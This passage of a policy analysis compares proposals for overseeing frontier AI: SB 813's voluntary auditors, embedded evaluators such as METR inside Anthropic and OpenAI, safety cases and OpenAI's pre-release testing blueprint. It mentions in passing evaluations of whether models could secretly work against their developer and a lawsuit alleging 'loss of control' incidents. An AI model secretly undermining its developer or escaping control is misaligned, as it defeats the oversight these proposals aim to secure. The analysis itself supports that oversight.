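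The scheme is voluntary under SB 813, so a developer can develop or release a model without hiring one of these organisations. If it does hire one, the developer still decides whether to release the model after the auditor has tested it, so there is no order to appeal against. Each auditor must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to hand over its findings about a client's model. A developer can therefore show the auditor a bad result without giving the state a reason to intervene.

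Earlier versions of the bill went further. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes one under which certification might have protected developers from liability. A later version, according to a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to set minimum standards for compliance and more advanced ones for safety. The signed law does not create a commission or protect developers from liability. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit of the model under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

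This gives developers a mild reason to volunteer, since a good audit may help them in court. It also gives them a reason to choose a lenient auditor. The law lets auditors charge market rates to the companies they assess but forbids payment that depends on the result. Even so, an auditor that criticises a client may lose the next contract. As remedies, Anthropic's framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that the industry could pay them through a common fund.

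Khan doubts that private auditors are needed. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Officials could assess those directly, might start sooner, and would not depend on fees from the companies. She accepts that a mixed system may make sense if the number of models grows. A state has less choice than the federal government because it has no classified intelligence or NSA.

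OpenAI endorsed SB 813 but would prefer Congress to require such assessments nationally. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that federal rules could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors who make only occasional visits depend on what the company shows them. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

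Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can remove certain narrow kinds of information, but METR may publicly disagree with a cut.

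Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest do narrow investigations and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at that level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Accenture to build up embedded evaluation, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

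Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks do not choose their examiners. METR also has no power to order Anthropic to do anything and can only publish its concerns. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR's terms address much of that criticism, but Anthropic granted them voluntarily and could presumably offer the next evaluator worse ones.

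OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
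| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The blogger welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. These are first pilots, though, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI plans further embedded work in the longer term. Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow up in early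 2027 with a study partly on how test results influence decisions to release a model. That study may be more useful for sharing those decisions than anything in the first round.

### Safety cases

Evaluators need something definite to evaluate, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, can provide it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

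Under an ordinary ban, someone has to show that a model is dangerous. If the developer instead needs an approved safety case before releasing a model, it has to show that the model is safe, and weak evidence counts against release.

OpenAI said in its November post on staged safety reviews that it had also introduced safety cases. A review before internal use can stop a model early. But OpenAI both writes the argument in a safety case and decides whether it is good enough, so the decision would be shared only if someone else had to approve that argument.

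It is also unclear how good such an argument can be. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. A regulator that insisted on that standard today might approve nothing, but if it accepted much less, it could approve a dangerous model because the safety case was well written. A written argument is still useful because it shows which assumptions the developer relied on and lets outside reviewers challenge the reasoning.

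Companies may agree on a common standard before any government does. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes an OpenAI proposal that would require developers to show adequate safeguards at a series of agreed capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

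### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June, would require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI for evaluation before public release, once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Following the rules would not give the developer blanket protection from liability for severe harm.

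This approach is stricter than leaving companies alone but doesn't require licensing. It largely removes companies' reason to hide things from the tester, since a bad result leads to publicity instead of an order. It also denies officials a tool they could use against a company they dislike.

Khan's main objection is that, in the worst cases, a published warning does not prevent a release, a later lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe, and the developer may be unable to pay the damages. OpenAI can reply that few companies would release a model against a public warning from government experts, because the warning would frighten customers and make any later lawsuit much harder to defend. That is probably true of an established company selling a hosted model, but less true of a developer in financial trouble or one about to publish weights that nobody can recall.

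Khan also criticises the deadline. If CAISI ran out of time for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. She reads a draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for the centre, and thinks the main difficulty with that budget would be the cost of scarce experts, whom the industry also wants to hire.

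Liability is the least developed part of the blueprint. OpenAI does not say how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or how far following the rules would help in court. Existing law allows some lawsuits. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The suit may make OpenAI more careful, but it came four months after the break-in.

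OpenAI has moved towards stricter rules since June. In September, OpenAI's Lehane called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, though he did not propose a government veto over individual releases. A law without a veto may be easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

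### Where the proposals differ

| | What triggers a stop? | Who has to prove what? | Notice | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | One of four violations | The agency, that a violation occurred | Not specified | Until the developer corrects the violation | Fast judicial review |
| Atlantic Council plan | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | The government, that the harm exists | Set in public criteria; Congress told within 48 hours | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | Set in public criteria |
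| SB 813 | No power to stop a release | Whoever sues, with any audit as evidence | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's internal safety cases | A failed company review | The developer, to its own reviewers | Not applicable | Until the company is satisfied | None outside the company |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No power to stop a release | Whoever sues, after the harm | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

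The burden of proof may matter most, because the evidence about a new model is usually uncertain. Most doubtful models will be released if the government has to prove danger, and most will be delayed if the developer has to prove safety. A law could use both rules, requiring the developer to prove safety before launch and the government to prove danger afterwards, when customers have come to depend on the model. The trigger for government action would also need to differ between the two stages. It is reasonable to require ongoing harm before officials withdraw a product that millions of people use, but that requirement makes no sense for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

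A notice requirement carries little risk when the developer hosts the model and can switch it off later. It could be disastrous with open weights, because the developer could publish them during the notice period. The law would have to forbid publication until that period ended.

The time limit on an order and the right to appeal it depend on each other. A 30-day limit protects a company only if officials can't keep renewing the order on thin evidence, and an appeal has to be decided before the order ends to be of any help. For Fable 5, a court would have had to rule within 18 days. Judges can work that fast in an emergency, but they would have needed a written reason to review, and Anthropic never received one.
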